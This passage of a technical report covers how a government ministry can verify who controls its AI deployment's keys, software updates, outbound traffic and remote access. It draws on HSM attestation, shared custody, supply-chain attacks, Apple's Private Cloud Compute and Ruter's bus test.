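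Both companies encrypt the data key twice, once with their own key material and once with the customer's. Neither AWS nor the customer can therefore decrypt anything alone, even though the customer holds the external key. AWS says that if the customer deletes the key's entry at AWS, nobody can recreate it from the customer's key material. The provider can cut off the customer as effectively as the customer can cut off the provider, though sovereignty marketing emphasizes the customer's power. If the provider closed the account, for example, the ciphertext couldn't be decrypted anywhere else.

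Keeping the key on the customer's own device also adds a point of failure. AWS warns that when the device is down or takes longer than about 250 milliseconds to reply, customers may be unable to start servers, open stored files or connect to databases that depend on it. An AWS product manager called the arrangement "your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path". In July 2026 Microsoft opened a preview of its own version. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* recommends it only where rules require the key to be outside Microsoft's data centres, and otherwise prefers an HSM that Microsoft hosts and the customer controls. Both companies would rather sell their standard services, but the extra point of failure is real.

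The ministry's servers are in a national data centre, so it can put an HSM in the next rack without involving foreign cloud providers. It then has to decide who administers the device. If the operator's staff hold all the administrator cards, the operator controls the "customer-held" key, and a foreign buyer of the operator would gain that control too.

### Proof that a key cannot leave the HSM

Some HSMs can sign a statement about a key they contain, using another key that the manufacturer certified. Thales' *Verifying HSM Authenticity or Key Attestation* describes a signing key that Thales creates inside each device during manufacture and that nobody can extract or replace. A valid statement proves that a particular key is inside an identified, genuine device.

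Google Cloud's *Verifying attestations* describes how to check keys held in Google's HSMs. The assessor downloads the attestation statement and two certificate chains, one leading to Google and one to the HSM's manufacturer, and verifies the signatures. The assessor then compares a hash in the statement with the hash of the key's full name to confirm that the statement is about the right key. The two most important fields show whether the key is extractable, which should be 0, and whether the HSM created the key (1) or someone imported it (0). Google offers to run its verification script in its own cloud, but an assessor who doubts Google should run it on a separate machine and get the manufacturer's root certificate from the manufacturer.

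A key that can't leave an HSM today can still have a copy elsewhere, so its origin matters. The HSM maker Securosys uses one flag, "extractable=false", to mean that the key can't leave from now on, and another, "never_extractable=true", to mean that it never has. If the vendor generated the ministry's main key on a laptop and then loaded it into the HSM, only the "never_extractable" flag would reveal the problem.

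Not every product offers such statements. PKI Consortium's *Remote key attestation* lists Google's Cloud HSM and Microsoft's Managed HSM as supporting them, but not AWS KMS, AWS CloudHSM or Microsoft's ordinary Key Vault. The hardware is probably not the obstacle, since the same page says AWS CloudHSM runs on devices from the chip company Marvell, as do the Google and Microsoft services.

Even a perfect statement doesn't show who may use the key. If the HSM decrypts whatever the vendor's software sends it, the vendor can make full use of the key without having a copy. The assessor therefore also needs the HSM's list of authorised users and programs.

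### Ceremony records and access logs

The future custodians of an important key often create it at a key ceremony, a scripted meeting held in front of witnesses. Good records include the script, any departures from it, the names of those present, the serial number of the HSM, the key's identifier, and who left with which smart card. The assessor can match the serial number and identifier against the HSM's signed statement to confirm that the records describe that device. For an HSM that can't produce a statement, the PKI Consortium mentions a formal audit of how the owner generated the key as an alternative. This is weaker evidence because it depends on the auditor having seen everything.

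Access logs record what happened to the key afterwards. An external key manager has an advantage because the customer's device and the provider keep separate logs. A request that appears in only one log needs an explanation.

Key-use logs can badly undercount how often data is read, because a program that has obtained a data key can open the same file a thousand times without contacting the HSM again. A single log entry could mean that a civil servant looked up one letter or that somebody copied the whole archive. To tell which happened, the assessor also needs the storage system's logs.

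### Timing a revocation

In a revocation test, the assessor has the main key's owner withdraw it and measures how long everything keeps working. The delay can be long. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a running server. Disabling the main key has no immediate effect because the server's hardware already has the data key. Access fails only when someone detaches the disk and tries to reattach it.

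Other services behave differently. Amazon's file storage can keep data keys for a few minutes, and *Caching for deleted keys*, a thread on AWS's user forum, gives a range of 5 minutes to 24 hours but no exact figures for each service. In the current version of Kubernetes' database encryption, the API server can keep using a data key "indefinitely", according to Kubernetes. The server must contact the key service again when it restarts.

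For the ministry, a test could run as follows:

1. List everything that uses the key, as AWS's *Disconnect an external key store* advises before a disconnection, and make sure that a backup of the key exists.
2. Start a script that sends the model a prompt and opens an old stored prompt every minute.
3. Disable the main key without deleting it, and write down the time.
4. Record when each function fails.
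5. Restart a copy of the model, then a server, then the API server, and record what doesn't come back.
6. Enable the key again and confirm that everything recovers.

The model would probably keep answering through step 4, because its weights are already in GPU memory. If the weights are on an encrypted disk, the restarts in step 5 are likely to fail. Since the operator shuts the model down every night, a key withdrawn on Tuesday afternoon might cause no trouble until Wednesday morning.

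Whether a long delay is desirable depends on the statement under test. Cached keys give the ministry time to repair a key manager that breaks down, but they also let an outsider who can read its data keep reading after the ministry tries to cut them off. Before the test, the ministry should set a minimum delay for the first case and a maximum for the second, and it may find that no single setting satisfies both.

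A successful test still can't show that nobody saved a data key while it was in memory. The contractor's backup key poses a simpler version of the same problem, because closing the contractor's account doesn't stop it from using a key it has already copied. The ministry would have to re-encrypt its backups under a new key and destroy the old copies. Even then, if the contractor has kept both an old backup and the key, it can read that backup indefinitely.

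### The arithmetic of shared custody

To avoid relying on one person, an organisation can split a key into n shares so that any k of them are enough to use it. Adi Shamir published the classic method in 1979. For k = 2, the key is the height at which a secret straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. A single share reveals nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any height. Two shares determine the line and therefore the key. For k = 3, the line is replaced by a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

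A party with m shares can act alone if m ≥ k. It can block everyone else if the others hold fewer than k shares, which means m > n − k.

Suppose the vendor's staff hold two of the shares in the ministry's main key.

| Rule | Can the vendor act alone? | Can the vendor block? | Further shares the vendor needs to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | No, 2 < 3 | No, 2 = 5 − 3 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | No, 2 < 4 | Yes, 2 > 5 − 4 | 2 |
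| 4 of 7 | No, 2 < 4 | No, 2 < 7 − 4 | 2 |

If the vendor holds two of five key shares, raising the threshold from 3 of 5 to 4 of 5 makes it harder for the vendor to use the key, but also gives it a veto. With five shares, 3 of 5 is the only rule under which the vendor can neither use the key alone nor block its use. However, if one of the three other custodians loses a card, the vendor can block use of the key. Under 4 of 7, the others hold five shares and can lose one without giving the vendor a veto.

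The assessor should count shares by who can give orders to the custodians. If the government of the vendor's country can already reach two of the five shares, and a support contractor from that country holds another, the government can reach three, which is enough to act under a 3-of-5 rule. External key managers with double encryption in effect create a 2-of-2 rule, under which both sides must agree, so either can block an action.

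The purpose of the shares also matters. In Microsoft's Managed HSM, the customer's custodians hold keys offline, and recovering the HSM requires a quorum of those keys. Ordinary access permissions control day-to-day decryption. A vendor with a veto over recovery therefore couldn't stop such a system during normal operation, but could prevent it from being restored after a fire.

### When the vendor holds the key to the weights

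Companies that sell access to secret weights have a reason to keep the key even when the model runs on a customer's premises, because a customer who can read the weights could copy them. In NVIDIA's published design for this situation, the model arrives encrypted, and a key-release service supplies the key only after attestation has confirmed which hardware and software will run it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* defines a separate role, the key-release authority, for whoever decides which software is approved.

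Fortanix's *How can enterprises deploy proprietary AI model on premises*, which promotes the company's own product, stresses that the customer never holds the keys. If a check fails, the weights stay encrypted and nobody on site can override the result. This protects the model's developer well against theft, but it also gives whoever controls the release service a kill switch. If they refuse the key or remove the customer's software from the approved list, the model won't load the next time it starts. An export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could block a model this way, even on servers that the customer owns and guards.

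The ministry avoids this because it has its own readable copy of the weights. If it switches to a model with secret weights, it should find out who runs the release service, in which country, and whether the service has to approve every start. Giving a custodian at home a spare key would remove the kill switch, but the developer would have to agree.

### Software that is allowed to decrypt

Programs that need to read the data can do so without the main key, no matter who holds it. The ministry's gateway decrypts every request, the inference program works on readable text, and the vendor's driver moves that text in and out of the GPUs. An administrator who can start programs on the cluster may also be able to attach a disk that the system has already unlocked, which doesn't require the main key either.

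The ministry could therefore keep its key in its own HSM, with signed proof that the key has never left and no shares in foreign hands, and still lose its prompts to an altered gateway. The HSM's log would show only a normal request from an approved program.

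## Checking who can change the software

The simplest way to alter the ministry's gateway is to send it an update. The new version has the same access as the old one, including the powers to read, observe and stop. It may also be able to change the list of keys from which the cluster accepts updates, so that the operator's own repairs no longer install. Anyone who can push an update that the cluster accepts can therefore gain the other four powers, as far as the updated program's permissions allow. A GPU driver's permissions are broad because part of it runs in the core of the operating system.

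Attackers have used this route against AI software. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) describes how someone hijacked the automated build process of ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision package, and added a cryptocurrency miner to the versions that users downloaded.

### From source code to a running program

An update usually goes through five steps:

1. Developers change the source code.
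2. A build server turns the source into files that a computer can run, often adding code from many other projects.
3. The publisher signs the finished files.
4. A registry or download server distributes them.
5. The deployment checks the signature, installs the files and restarts the program.

An attacker who interferes at step 1 or 2 doesn't need to steal a signing key, because the publisher signs whatever the build produces. In 2020 attackers altered the build process of SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the resulting software, which carried the company's genuine signature.

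| Software | How it arrives | Whose signature counts | Can the operator make its own version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration software | Container images (packaged programs) from a registry | The vendor's, if the operator has turned on signature checks | Yes, if the licence and the source code allow it |
| GPU driver | A package of compiled files, sometimes with firmware inside | The vendor's | Only for parts with available source code |
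| Firmware | A file that the chip checks before running it | The manufacturer's, checked against a key fixed in the hardware | Usually not |
| Model weights | Very large data files | Often nobody's, so the operator compares hashes | Yes, by training the model further |

Weights are different because it isn't practical to repeat the training and check that it produces the same file. A matching hash doesn't show how the developer made the file. Some older file formats for weights can also contain code that runs when a server loads the file, so an update to the weights can change the software too.

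### Listing the update sources

The assessor can start with the configuration, which lists the registries that supply the cluster's images, the package repositories for each server, and any scripts that download weights when the model starts. Some updates arrive by other routes, such as a support engineer's laptop or a driver package that contains new firmware.

Who can change the software also depends on which source the installer uses when two offer a package with the same name. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Test versions of the AI library PyTorch needed a package of that name from PyTorch's own server, but the installer installed the public one.

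A software bill of materials (SBOM) helps with the inventory. It is a machine-readable list of a program's components, usually with their versions and suppliers. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, the operator can search the list to see whether the cluster uses that component. But an SBOM is only a declaration, usually by the vendor, and it can omit components. It also doesn't show who can replace them. The assessor can compare it with a scanning tool's output, although scanners often miss code copied from another project.

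### Who holds the signing keys

A machine that checks signatures has a list of public keys it accepts. The assessor should read this list on the machines themselves, since they will still accept updates signed with a former supplier's key if nobody removed it from the list. For each key, the assessor should ask the same questions as for encryption keys, starting with who can use the matching private key. An HSM stops thieves from copying the vendor's signing key, but if the build server can request signatures automatically, anyone who controls that server can sign updates.

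The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for update systems, limits the damage from a stolen key by dividing the work among four roles:

- **Root** lists the valid keys for every role. Its own keys normally stay offline.
- **Targets** signs the hashes of the updates.
- **Snapshot** signs a list of which signed files belong together, so that an attacker can't mix old and new ones.
- **Timestamp** signs a short-lived statement of what is current, so that an attacker can't hide a new patch by endlessly presenting an old list.

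Each role can require signatures from k of n keys. Suppose the ministry wants every update to have the operator's consent and the approval of either the vendor or the national cybersecurity agency. If each of the three has one key, a 2-of-3 rule fails, because the vendor and the agency could install an update without the operator. Giving the operator two keys out of four and requiring three signatures solves this. The operator needs one more signature, while the vendor and the agency together have only two. The vendor has no veto either, so the operator and the agency could approve a patch that the vendor refuses to sign. (Rival states could in principle share the signing of firmware in a similar way.)

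Three valid signatures prove that the holders of three keys approved the file, but not that any of them examined it. If the operator signs whatever the vendor sends, the rule gives the ministry little protection.

### Whether the operator has to approve

At the ministry, the operator could keep a local copy of the registry, add new versions by hand, and block the cluster from downloading from anywhere else. Kubernetes can also use an admission controller, a program that rejects any image the operator hasn't approved. Approvals should identify images by hash, not by names such as "gateway:2.1", because a publisher can later attach the same name to a different image.

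The assessor can then test the block by trying to install a harmless vendor-signed update through every route, including the driver repository, the firmware tool and the vendor's support login. The test should also cover anyone who can edit the approval list or turn off the admission controller.

Urgent updates are often delivered by a separate route. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Customers could choose to stay a version or two behind on CrowdStrike's software, but that setting didn't apply to this type of file.

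### Comparing the running version with the approved one

Even if the operator approved every file on a server, the server may be running something else. A new driver typically takes effect only after the old one has stopped, so the old version can still be in memory when the new one is already on the disk. For containers, the assessor can get the hash of each running image from Kubernetes and compare it with the hashes the operator approved. For weights, the assessor computes the hash of the files that the inference program loads.

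These comparisons assume that what the system reports about itself is accurate. Malicious firmware can give a false version number, and an altered cluster can return the approved hash for an unapproved program. Measurements signed by the hardware are harder to falsify.

### Rebuilding software to check it

Approving a file's hash is of limited use if nobody knows what the file does. Engineers can read the source code of open-source software, but the ministry installs compiled files, and a signature doesn't prove that those files came from that source. With a reproducible build, other people can compile the same source and get identical files. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes the purpose as letting several third parties agree on whether someone compromised a build.

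Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has gone furthest in making this routine. In May, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages can no longer enter "testing", the collection that becomes the next release, unless others can reproduce them. Existing packages are not allowed to become less reproducible. An independent server, reproduce.debian.net, tries to rebuild the packages Debian distributes, according to the February report from Reproducible Builds (2026). Older packages can also remain reproducible. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) cites work by Malka and colleagues, who rebuilt packages from 2017 to 2023 for another software collection, Nix, and found that reproducibility was good and rose over time.

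Python packages, which much AI software depends on, do far worse. Dietrich and White collected 12,180 popular releases from PyPI and excluded 1,731 with compiled parts because neither of their rebuilding tools, macaron and oss-rebuild, handles them. Macaron rebuilt 68.0% of the rest, and oss-rebuild rebuilt 56.5%. Only 15.4% of macaron's rebuilds and 19.1% of oss-rebuild's were identical to the published files.

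Most of these mismatches are probably harmless. Compilers, timestamps and the order of files in an archive can all change the result. Dietrich and White wrote a program that uses fixed rules to ignore such differences. Among rebuilds from equivalent source code, it found that 60.2% of macaron's and 78.9% of oss-rebuild's were equivalent to the originals. A match is therefore strong evidence that the software was built from the stated source, while a mismatch alone is weak evidence of tampering. The study also leaves out GPU programs such as vLLM, which matter most at the ministry, because they contain compiled parts.

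Even if a rebuild perfectly matches the released program, both may contain a backdoor. In 2024 an engineer discovered one in xz, a compression program found in most versions of Linux. The attacker had become one of the project's maintainers and hidden the malicious code in the source archive, so anyone who rebuilt the program from that archive would have reproduced the backdoor. A compromised compiler could also insert the same flaw into everyone's rebuilds. Distribution can cause problems even after a good build. According to Reproducible Builds (2025), Google's Play Store broke reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal.

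### How a transparency log works

A vendor acting under a government order could sign two versions of the same release and send the altered one only to the ministry, and both signatures would be valid. A transparency log, which is a public, append-only list of release hashes, makes this harder to hide because the ministry's installer can reject any update whose hash isn't listed.

Many logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. If a log holds four updates, its server hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs, and combines the two pair hashes into a single root hash, which it signs. To prove that the third update is in the log, the server sends the fourth update's hash and the combined hash of the first two. The installer hashes its own copy of the third update, combines the result with the two hashes it received, and checks that it gets the signed root. The proof needs only one hash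 for each level of the tree, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. A related proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

The log's operator could keep two different lists and show one of them only to the ministry. Independent witnesses can catch this by comparing the root hashes that different users receive.

Sigstore, a free service for open-source developers, combines such a log with a signing method that needs no permanent key to guard. The developer or build server logs in with an existing identity, receives a certificate valid for about ten minutes, and signs the file. The signature is then recorded in the public log. Someone who takes over the developer's account can still sign, but the developer can spot the unexpected entry in the log. The ministry also has to configure its installer to check who signed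 the file, or the installer will accept a valid signature from a stranger.

A log entry proves that the publisher disclosed the update's hash, but not that the update is safe or that anyone has examined it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs the best-known AI service built around a published software log. Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which it announced in June 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the log restricts what its servers can run:

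1. Apple signs each production release and adds its measurements to an append-only log.
2. A server's hardware loads only code that Apple has signed, and the server attests to what it loaded.
3. The user's device checks that this software is in the log, and encrypts the request so that only servers that pass the check can read it.
4. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if relevant updates come out.

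If Apple released a hostile version, outsiders might therefore have to wait up to 90 days before they could inspect it. Apple couldn't remove the release's log entry without being detected, so the log deters such a release more than it prevents one. The checks in step 3 also run in software that Apple supplies and can update.

Researchers can also use Apple's Virtual Research Environment, a simulated PCC server for the Mac, to check the consistency of the log and start up published releases, SecurityWeek reported. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious flaw that a researcher called Drinor found with it. The first program to run on a PCC server unpacked downloaded archives without checking the file names inside them. A specially made archive could therefore write files elsewhere on the server with full administrator rights, and Drinor used this to redirect the server's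 telemetry to a machine he controlled. In the published source code, a function meant to validate the configuration was empty.

Apple paid $150,000 to the outsider who found the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, lists it as fixed in PCC release 5E290.3. His discovery supports publishing software, since Apple had missed the problem. But the flawed releases were genuine, so they would have passed a device's check against the log.

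Outsiders can check less about how the published source code relates to the live service. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that Apple releases only part of the source and that researchers can't reproduce the builds. When they overwrote the signature on one of the tokens that authorise a device to use PCC, the live service still accepted the token, although the published code contains a check that should have rejected it. The consequences were limited because a request also needed a second, valid token. After they reported this and other problems, Apple clarified its documentation but left the checks unchanged.

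Loutfi (2026), in *Sovereign clouds*, argues that a measurement proves very little if outsiders cannot audit the software, reproduce the build or verify the signing process. Her employer, Canonical, sells services around open-source software. Her claim seems too strong, since Drinor found his flaw in PCC without a reproducible build. But the mismatch over tokens shows why reading the published source is a poor substitute for testing the compiled release.

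Another limit of a log is that a listed program can pass every check and still keep users' data. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) describes a small imitation of PCC with two image-processing programs, both listed in its log. One only processed photographs, while the other also kept data from which someone could reconstruct a small version of each picture almost perfectly. The client accepted both programs because it had no rule about what an approved program could do with its input, and it received identical images from them for all 27 test photographs. Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple retains photographs this way. They recommend restricting what such programs can store and send out, and an assessor could ask for the same restrictions on the ministry's gateway.

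In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, with NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the company's devices will still trust only Apple-approved software, and that an append-only ledger will list all the Google hardware involved. Attestation for components that could leak user data must rest on at least two independent vendors. The full protections weren't in place at the announcement, and Apple planned to phase them in over the summer. It promised researchers access to live servers and an updated security guide later in the year.

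InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes systems architect Jonathan Sandhu, who asks what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that Apple would have fought. If the system works as Apple describes, Google couldn't comply by installing its own software, because users' devices would reject it. Google could still turn off the machines. An order to Apple would be more dangerous because only Apple approves the software, but any altered release would have to appear in the log.

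### The cost of waiting before an update

A ministry that doesn't fully trust its vendor might wait 14 days before installing each update. This delays security fixes as well as hostile changes.

The wait helps only if someone discovers the hostile change before it ends. PyTorch found the malicious torchtriton package about five days after it appeared, so a 14-day hold would have kept it out. The xz backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks and the SolarWinds one for about nine months. A hold is also unlikely to catch an update made only for the ministry, because no other customer would receive it and notice the problem first. Adding a transparency log helps, since outsiders can at least see that an unusual release exists.

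The risk of holding an update depends on how quickly attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. They can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, so releasing a fix often helps them. If attacks begin X days after the release and the ministry holds updates for H days, it is exposed for H − X days when H is larger than X. With attacks from day 3, a 14-day hold leaves it exposed for 11 days and a 7-day hold for 4, though either hold would have stopped the torchtriton attack.

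A ministry could install urgent fixes sooner and hold all other updates. But if the vendor decides which updates are urgent, it can label a hostile one as urgent. The operator or the national cybersecurity agency should make that decision, ideally after comparing the new version with the current one. Keeping the previous version ready also helps in case the new one causes trouble, although some firmware cannot be rolled back.

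Cutting off the vendor completely is like holding back its updates indefinitely. SEAL-2 allows a service to keep running unpatched in this way. The European Commission's criteria cover whether a provider can develop, test and apply patches without non-EU vendors, and which jurisdiction governs the distribution of updates, but the main requirements listed for SEAL-2 don't include independent patching. Disconnecting the ministry's cluster would make it harder to attack from abroad, but civil servants would still feed it documents from outside, and the number of known flaws in its software would keep growing.

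### Escrow and local patching

One answer is source-code escrow, in which the vendor deposits its source code with a third party that hands it to the customer if an agreed event occurs. Many agreements are written with bankruptcy in mind, so the ministry would need one that also covers a government order to stop support. The escrow agent should be outside the vendor's jurisdiction, or the same government could forbid the handover.

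Companies rarely publish what happened after an escrow release, but the PyPI study gives some idea of how hard it can be to build software from someone else's source. Macaron failed on 32% of the releases it tried, even though the source was often public and the packages had no compiled parts. In 41.9% of those failures it couldn't identify the source repository, and in another 18.9% something needed for the build was unavailable. A skilled engineer would fix many of these failures, but a GPU driver is much harder to build than a typical Python package.

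The ministry should check that its deposit works before a crisis. Its engineers, or the escrow agent, can build the software from the deposit and compare the result with the version on the cluster. If the build is reproducible, matching hashes prove that the deposit is complete and current. Otherwise, they would have to install the result on a spare server and test it.

Local patching has worked for individual flaws, even without source code. At the end of 2005, the programmer Ilfak Guilfanov released a patch for a dangerous flaw in how Windows handled image files, several days before Microsoft released its own. Long-term maintenance is harder, particularly for GPUs. Volunteers in the Nouveau project wrote an open-source driver for NVIDIA's chips, largely by reverse engineering. From 2014, new NVIDIA chips required firmware signed by the company, and for years Nouveau couldn't run many of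 them at full speed because it lacked suitable signed firmware. Source code in escrow wouldn't have helped without a signing key that the chips accepted.

At the ministry, the components the operator is most likely to be able to fix without the vendor are open-source ones such as Kubernetes and vLLM, which it can patch itself or with help from another firm. The assessor could test this ability in a rehearsal by picking an old flaw in the driver or the orchestration software, withholding the vendor's patch, and timing how long the operator's engineers take to write, build, sign and install their own.

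## Checking what leaves the system and who can log in

Besides updates, the traffic crossing the ministry's boundary includes telemetry sent to the vendor, remote sessions in which support engineers fix faults, and calls from programs on the cluster to outside services that check logins, store logs or filter content. All of this may use the same kind of encrypted web connection. An assessor who sees only encrypted traffic to the vendor can't tell whether it carries a temperature reading or the session of an engineer with administrator rights.

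| Traffic | Example | Powers it can give an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | The driver reports load and faults | Observe, and read if reports include logs or memory contents |
| Remote support | An engineer repairs the orchestration software | Read, change, stop |
| Identity service | A foreign company checks every login | Stop, by refusing logins, and whatever an account allows, by vouching for an impostor |
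| Logging service | A foreign company stores the gateway's logs | Observe, and read if the logs contain prompts |
| Content filter | An outside classifier checks each prompt | Read, and stop individual answers |

Knowing which side opened the connection doesn't help much. A later article from CNCF describes OpenChoreo, an open-source platform in which the clusters that run the workloads always open the connection to the control plane. This keeps the clusters' API servers off the internet. But the control plane sends its instructions back over those same connections, so it could still direct the clusters even if a firewall blocked all incoming connections to them. Many remote support tools work the same way.

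### Recording traffic at the boundary

The assessor can find out what crosses the boundary as follows:

1. List every route out of the server room, including the management network, mobile modems, and the laptops and USB drives that engineers carry in.
2. Attach a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, to every cable. Recording software on the servers is less reliable because an altered server could leave out its own traffic.
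3. Record for at least a month, to catch a permit renewal, an update and a support session. Restart a server and cause a harmless fault during that time, since some programs contact the vendor only when something breaks.
4. Sort the traffic into flows by source, destination, time and volume, and match each flow to a documented purpose.
5. Block every flow without one, and see what stops working.
6. Repeat the exercise after every update.

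Step 4 usually turns up data flows that nobody at the ministry chose. NGINX Gateway Fabric, a gateway for Kubernetes clusters, reports the cluster's identifier, Kubernetes version and number of servers unless the operator opts out during installation, according to NGINX's *Product telemetry*. That reporting is fairly harmless, but requests to look up internet names deserve more suspicion because they often pass through a firewall unchecked, and a program can encode stolen data in the names it looks up.

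The recording shows only traffic that has occurred, so it misses a program that sends nothing until a certain date. The block in step 5 also stops that program's traffic, unless the traffic uses an approved flow.

Updates can change approved outbound traffic. The release notes for NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, a monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, record several such changes. Version 1.3 began sending the machine inventory to a separate address and made the regular "still running" signals independent of other telemetry. By version 1.6, the program on each server also reported how often it ran its checks. An operator who had reviewed the traffic under version 1.2 would have needed to review it again.

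### What encryption hides

A recording of an encrypted connection shows the destination's address, the timing and volume of the traffic, and often the server's name, but not the content.

An inspection proxy can reveal much of what encryption hides. It sits at the system's boundary, where it decrypts each connection, records the content and encrypts it again before sending it on. Programs inside the system have to accept the proxy's certificate, but some accept only the vendor's. Those programs' connections fail, so the operator has to exempt the programs from inspection or do without them. The proxy also creates a new risk, because its administrator can read any passwords and prompts that pass through it.

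The vendor can give the assessor the temporary keys for each connection, so that the assessor can decrypt the recording. The decrypted recording is much better evidence than a readable copy prepared by the vendor, which could leave something out. If the program is open-source, the operator can also build it from source and read exactly what it sends. But a decrypted report may contain a string of random-looking characters, and nobody can tell by looking whether it is a serial number or an encrypted password.

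### What a volume limit protects

An operator who can't read outgoing data can still limit how much leaves. Suppose the limit is 1 megabyte a day in total and the model's weights take up 1 terabyte, which is a million megabytes. Sending out the weights would take a million days, or about 2,700 years. To get them out in a month, a thief would have to send 33 gigabytes a day, which would be easy to notice.

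| What leaves | Size | Time at a steady 1 megabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 1 terabyte | About 2,700 years |
| A small add-on file from further training | 100 megabytes | 100 days |
| 10,000 letters of 4 kilobytes each | 40 megabytes | 40 days |
| One 256-bit key | 32 bytes | About 3 seconds |

The limit therefore protects a company with secret weights well. The ministry's weights are public, so it would be harmed more by losing its letters or keys, and a single day's allowance is enough to send out 31,250 keys.

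A program can even leak a key without adding any data to its traffic, by changing when it sends messages. If it sends a status signal every minute, it can send the signal slightly early to mean 0 and slightly late to mean 1. At one bit per minute, a 256-bit key would take a little over four hours to send. The operator can disrupt this by having a relay collect the signals and forward them at fixed times.

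Limiting outgoing data does not protect against incoming commands. The vendor's server can send a stop command as a single bit in an ordinary reply. If the software halts when it receives no reply, the vendor can also stop it by not replying.

### Checking support sessions

The ministry said that nobody outside the ministry and the operator can read a prompt, even during a support session. To make that plausible, the operator can keep the vendor's accounts disabled until the operator opens a support ticket, and have them expire after a few hours. The vendor's engineers connect through a jump server, an intermediate machine that records the session, while an operator employee watches and can cut the connection.

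The assessor can compare the tickets, the jump server's recordings and the traffic at the boundary. Any connection without a ticket needs an explanation. The assessor should also have a vendor engineer try to log in without a ticket, and again after an approved session has expired. If the vendor's own login system checks the engineer's identity, the vendor can give more people access without telling the operator.

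A session recording shows what the engineer typed, but a program the engineer uploaded may do much more. Uploaded files should therefore go through the same approval as updates.

Prompts can also reach the vendor without anyone logging in. Support staff often ask customers for diagnostic files, and the operator's employee might in good faith send a copy of the gateway's memory, which could contain readable letters and the keys to stored ones. It is safer to reproduce the fault on a spare server with invented letters and send the file from there.

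### Management controllers on the servers

Most data-centre servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer with its own processor and software and usually its own network port. It keeps working when the server is switched off. An administrator can use it to cut the power, see the server's screen, start the server from a different disk or replace firmware. At the ministry, someone with access to eight such controllers could stop the whole deployment without going through Kubernetes, and the cluster's logs might show only that the servers disappeared.

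In June 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in MegaRAC, controller software used by several server makers. The flaw let them in without a valid login.

A tap on the main network can miss these controllers, so the management network needs its own tap. Unplugging the management cable may not isolate them, because some controllers can share the server's main port or switch to it when their own port loses its connection. The assessor should find every controller's address, list its accounts and try to reach it from outside and from an ordinary server. Ideally, the management network has no route to the internet and administrators reach it only through the jump server. Network switches and remotely controlled power strips need the same checks.

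### Ruter's test of two buses

In 2025 Ruter, which is responsible for public transport in Oslo and Akershus, ran one of the best-known tests of a vendor's remote access. It put two electric buses in an isolated environment inside a mountain. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* says that one was a new Yutong from China and the other a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands. Ruter tested whether the buses could be used for surveillance and whether the supplier could affect them remotely.

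The Yutong bus had a mobile connection through a Romanian SIM card, which the manufacturer could use for software updates and diagnostics. The connection gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates over the air. Experts also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and the platform's provider has since addressed them. An assessor would add that provider to the list of parties that might be able to control the bus.

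Ruter did not report that anyone had stopped the bus remotely, and it found no evidence that anyone had misused the access, according to ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses*. But the lack of known misuse has little bearing on what Yutong could do in a crisis. According to Fortune (2025), Yutong said that it stores the data in Germany and that the data are encrypted and used only for maintenance and improvement. This reply is about who can read the data and doesn't address the worry that Yutong could stop the buses.

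The test also can't show that Chinese buses are riskier than Dutch ones, because it compared one new bus with one older bus. Ruter now says the findings are about the technology that connects modern buses to the internet, not about where the buses are made.

Ruter first said the bus cameras had no internet connection and so could not send pictures out. In its June 2026 update, *How we work with preparedness and security*, Ruter says the cameras do send images over the internet, through a system fitted later, but only to the companies that operate the buses. A traffic recording matched to documented purposes is meant to settle questions such as what the cameras send and to whom.

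Ruter considered the Yutong bus easy to isolate because its critical systems had only one route to the outside. Ruter has since introduced a way to monitor and delay signals before they reach the bus. In *Et SIM-kort fra eller til løser ikke sikkerhetsutfordringen*, Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) dispute some commentators' conclusion that removing the SIM card would be enough, since nobody demonstrated this in the test. They add that signals can also reach a modern vehicle by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and that a hidden electronic SIM could replace the card. Tjomsland belongs to the test project, which had only suggested isolating the communications module and planned to test SIM removal in autumn 2026.

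They also note that the manufacturer controls the update process and encrypts the updates. Delaying an encrypted update gives Ruter time to block it, but Ruter may need the manufacturer's help to find out what the update would do.

### NVIDIA's fleet monitoring

The ministry's GPU vendor may offer a monitoring service. In 2025 NVIDIA announced an optional one that customers would install themselves, and said its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in 2026 and is free.

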